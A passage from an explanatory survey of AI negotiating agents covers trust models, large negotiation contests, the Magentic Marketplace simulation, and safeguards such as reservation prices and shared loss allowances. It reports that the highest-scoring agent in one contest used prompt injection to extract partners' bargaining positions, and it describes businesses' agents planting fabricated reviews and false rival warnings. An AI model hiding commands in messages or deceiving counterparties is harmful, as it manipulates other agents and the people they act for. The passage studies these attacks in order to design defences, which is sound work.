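As a buyer, the agent at first occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance, because the quality of each product is independent of the last. But a seller's honesty carries over from round to round. In 102 games, products bought in these second chances were good 4.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% for products bought from trusted sellers. Arnold removed the second chances. Permanent distrust is reasonable here because the seller sees the quality before recommending, so a seller who recommends a bad product does so knowingly. It would be harsher in markets where honest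 sellers also make mistakes.

Arnold also measured how much the partner models helped, by replacing them with fixed assumptions in games against 11 kinds of simulated partner.

| Game | Average score with partner models | Average score with fixed assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.238 | 0.234 |
| Price negotiation | −0.251 | −0.262 |
| Persuasion | 0.269 | 0.312 |

The models made almost no difference in the first two games and lowered the score in the third, persuasion. Arnold describes this loss as a tradeoff for protection against deceptive sellers, who were rarer in the simulation. But the agent did better without its trust model against all 11 kinds of partner, including one that bluffed on half of its bad products. Arnold didn't measure the models' contribution in live games, where the agent finished 55th of 198 teams. It usually met a partner only once or twice and learned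 the partner's identity in about half the games, so it had little chance to use what it had learned earlier.

### Large contests and simulated markets

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger contest. They asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

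Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while more assertive instructions led agents to get more out of the deals they reached. In the lease and job negotiations, friendly agents still earned more overall, because failing to agree left agents so much worse off.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands for a language model in an ordinary message. Its messages made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could offer. The attack gave it an accurate partner model without having to infer one from behaviour. The agents it faced rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. These ratings lowered its overall ranking, but a rating given after a single negotiation cannot protect the agent that gave it during that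 negotiation.

The best all-round agent in the contest prepared before each negotiation. It set the price at which it would walk away, considered what its partner might want, and kept this analysis from the partner. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how its partners rated it. The contest shows which instructions worked well on average, but not whether agents learned to adapt to a particular partner, because agents met only once in each scenario.

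In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents answered them. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and feature the customer needed, such as parking. Some models came close to the best possible total for customers when the market showed each agent the three best matches, but they did less well when they had to search for themselves.

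When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A business that knew this could win customers by answering first, without lying. Few of these agents gathered enough offers to compare businesses, let alone to model how each would respond to bargaining.

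### Limits that hold whatever the partner says

In a small poker game, a program can calculate the most a strategy can lose by computing the best response to it. Nobody can do this for an open conversation, because there is no complete list of things a partner might say and no reliable forecast of how a language model will react to each. However, the agent's possible losses depend mainly on the commitments it can make, which a designer can restrict.

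The simplest restriction is a *reservation price*, the worst price at which the agent may make a deal. Suppose a seller's agent may not sell a table for less than the $60 it is worth to its owner. If walking away costs nothing, the owner can't lose money on the sale, however persuasive the buyer is, so the limit guarantees the safety value, which here is the payoff of no deal. It does not guarantee a good price, since a buyer who would have paid $100 could still talk the agent down to $61.

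A cap on concessions gives some further protection. Arnold's agent lowers its price on a schedule that depends mostly on how much of the negotiation has passed. With its published settings, an opening price of $100 and a minimum of $60, it would ask about $82 halfway through. A clever argument can't make the price fall faster, but a partner who knows the schedule can wait for a lower price. In unlimited bargaining games, the agent also keeps its own share between 30% and 70% for most of the game, which limits the damage from a wrong estimate of the partner's patience.

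That protection ends near the deadline. The bargaining games that were supposed to be unlimited stopped at about round 100, and from round 97 the agent accepts any positive offer. This makes sense for a single game, since the agent would otherwise get nothing, but a partner who knows the rule can hold out until then and offer almost nothing. Refusing less than a fair share, as LAFF does, would remove the reward for waiting, but some games would end without a deal.

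These limits work best when a separate program enforces them. If the language model decides what to sign, a hidden command might make it ignore its reservation price. If the model only writes messages, the command can't change the price, and the model can't reveal a minimum it was never given. *Magentic Marketplace* usefully separates chat from payment. A business sends a formal proposal that lists items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent pays by accepting it, so nothing in the chat can change the bill.

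A restaurant may still make false claims outside the formal proposal, such as saying it has parking. Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by giving businesses invented restaurant awards, fabricated reviews and false warnings about food poisoning at rivals. A price limit offers little protection if the product isn't what the seller described. If a $20 meal is worth $40 to the customer when it is suitable and nothing when it isn't, the agent should buy only if it thinks the claims are more than 50% likely to be true. It can check the claims against an independent source, pay after delivery, or ignore claims it can't check.

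An agent that answers every concession with one of equal size must also judge what the partner's concession is worth. If it relies on what the partner claims to be giving up, the partner can win real concessions by giving up books it doesn't value, as the 2017 agents did. The agent should count only what the concession is worth to its own user. In the example, the books and the ball were worth 6 to the person, though they were worth nothing to the agent that gave them up.

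Some of the statistical safeguards also apply to language-model agents. When partners state their intentions in a form that a program can compare with their actions, as in Shi and colleagues' games, a betting test can check whether they break their word more often than they should. The program would have to keep a separate record for each kind of game and recognise a partner who returns under another name.

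A limit on each deal doesn't limit the total loss. If a thousand copies of a shopping agent could each spend $20 on an unverified claim, they could lose $20,000 to the same trick. If they shared a loss allowance of $500 and reserved $20 of it before each such purchase, they could lose money on at most 25 purchases before they had to stop. The copies would have to report bad purchases promptly and return the reserved money after good ones, or the allowance would soon run out and block purchases from honest sellers as well.
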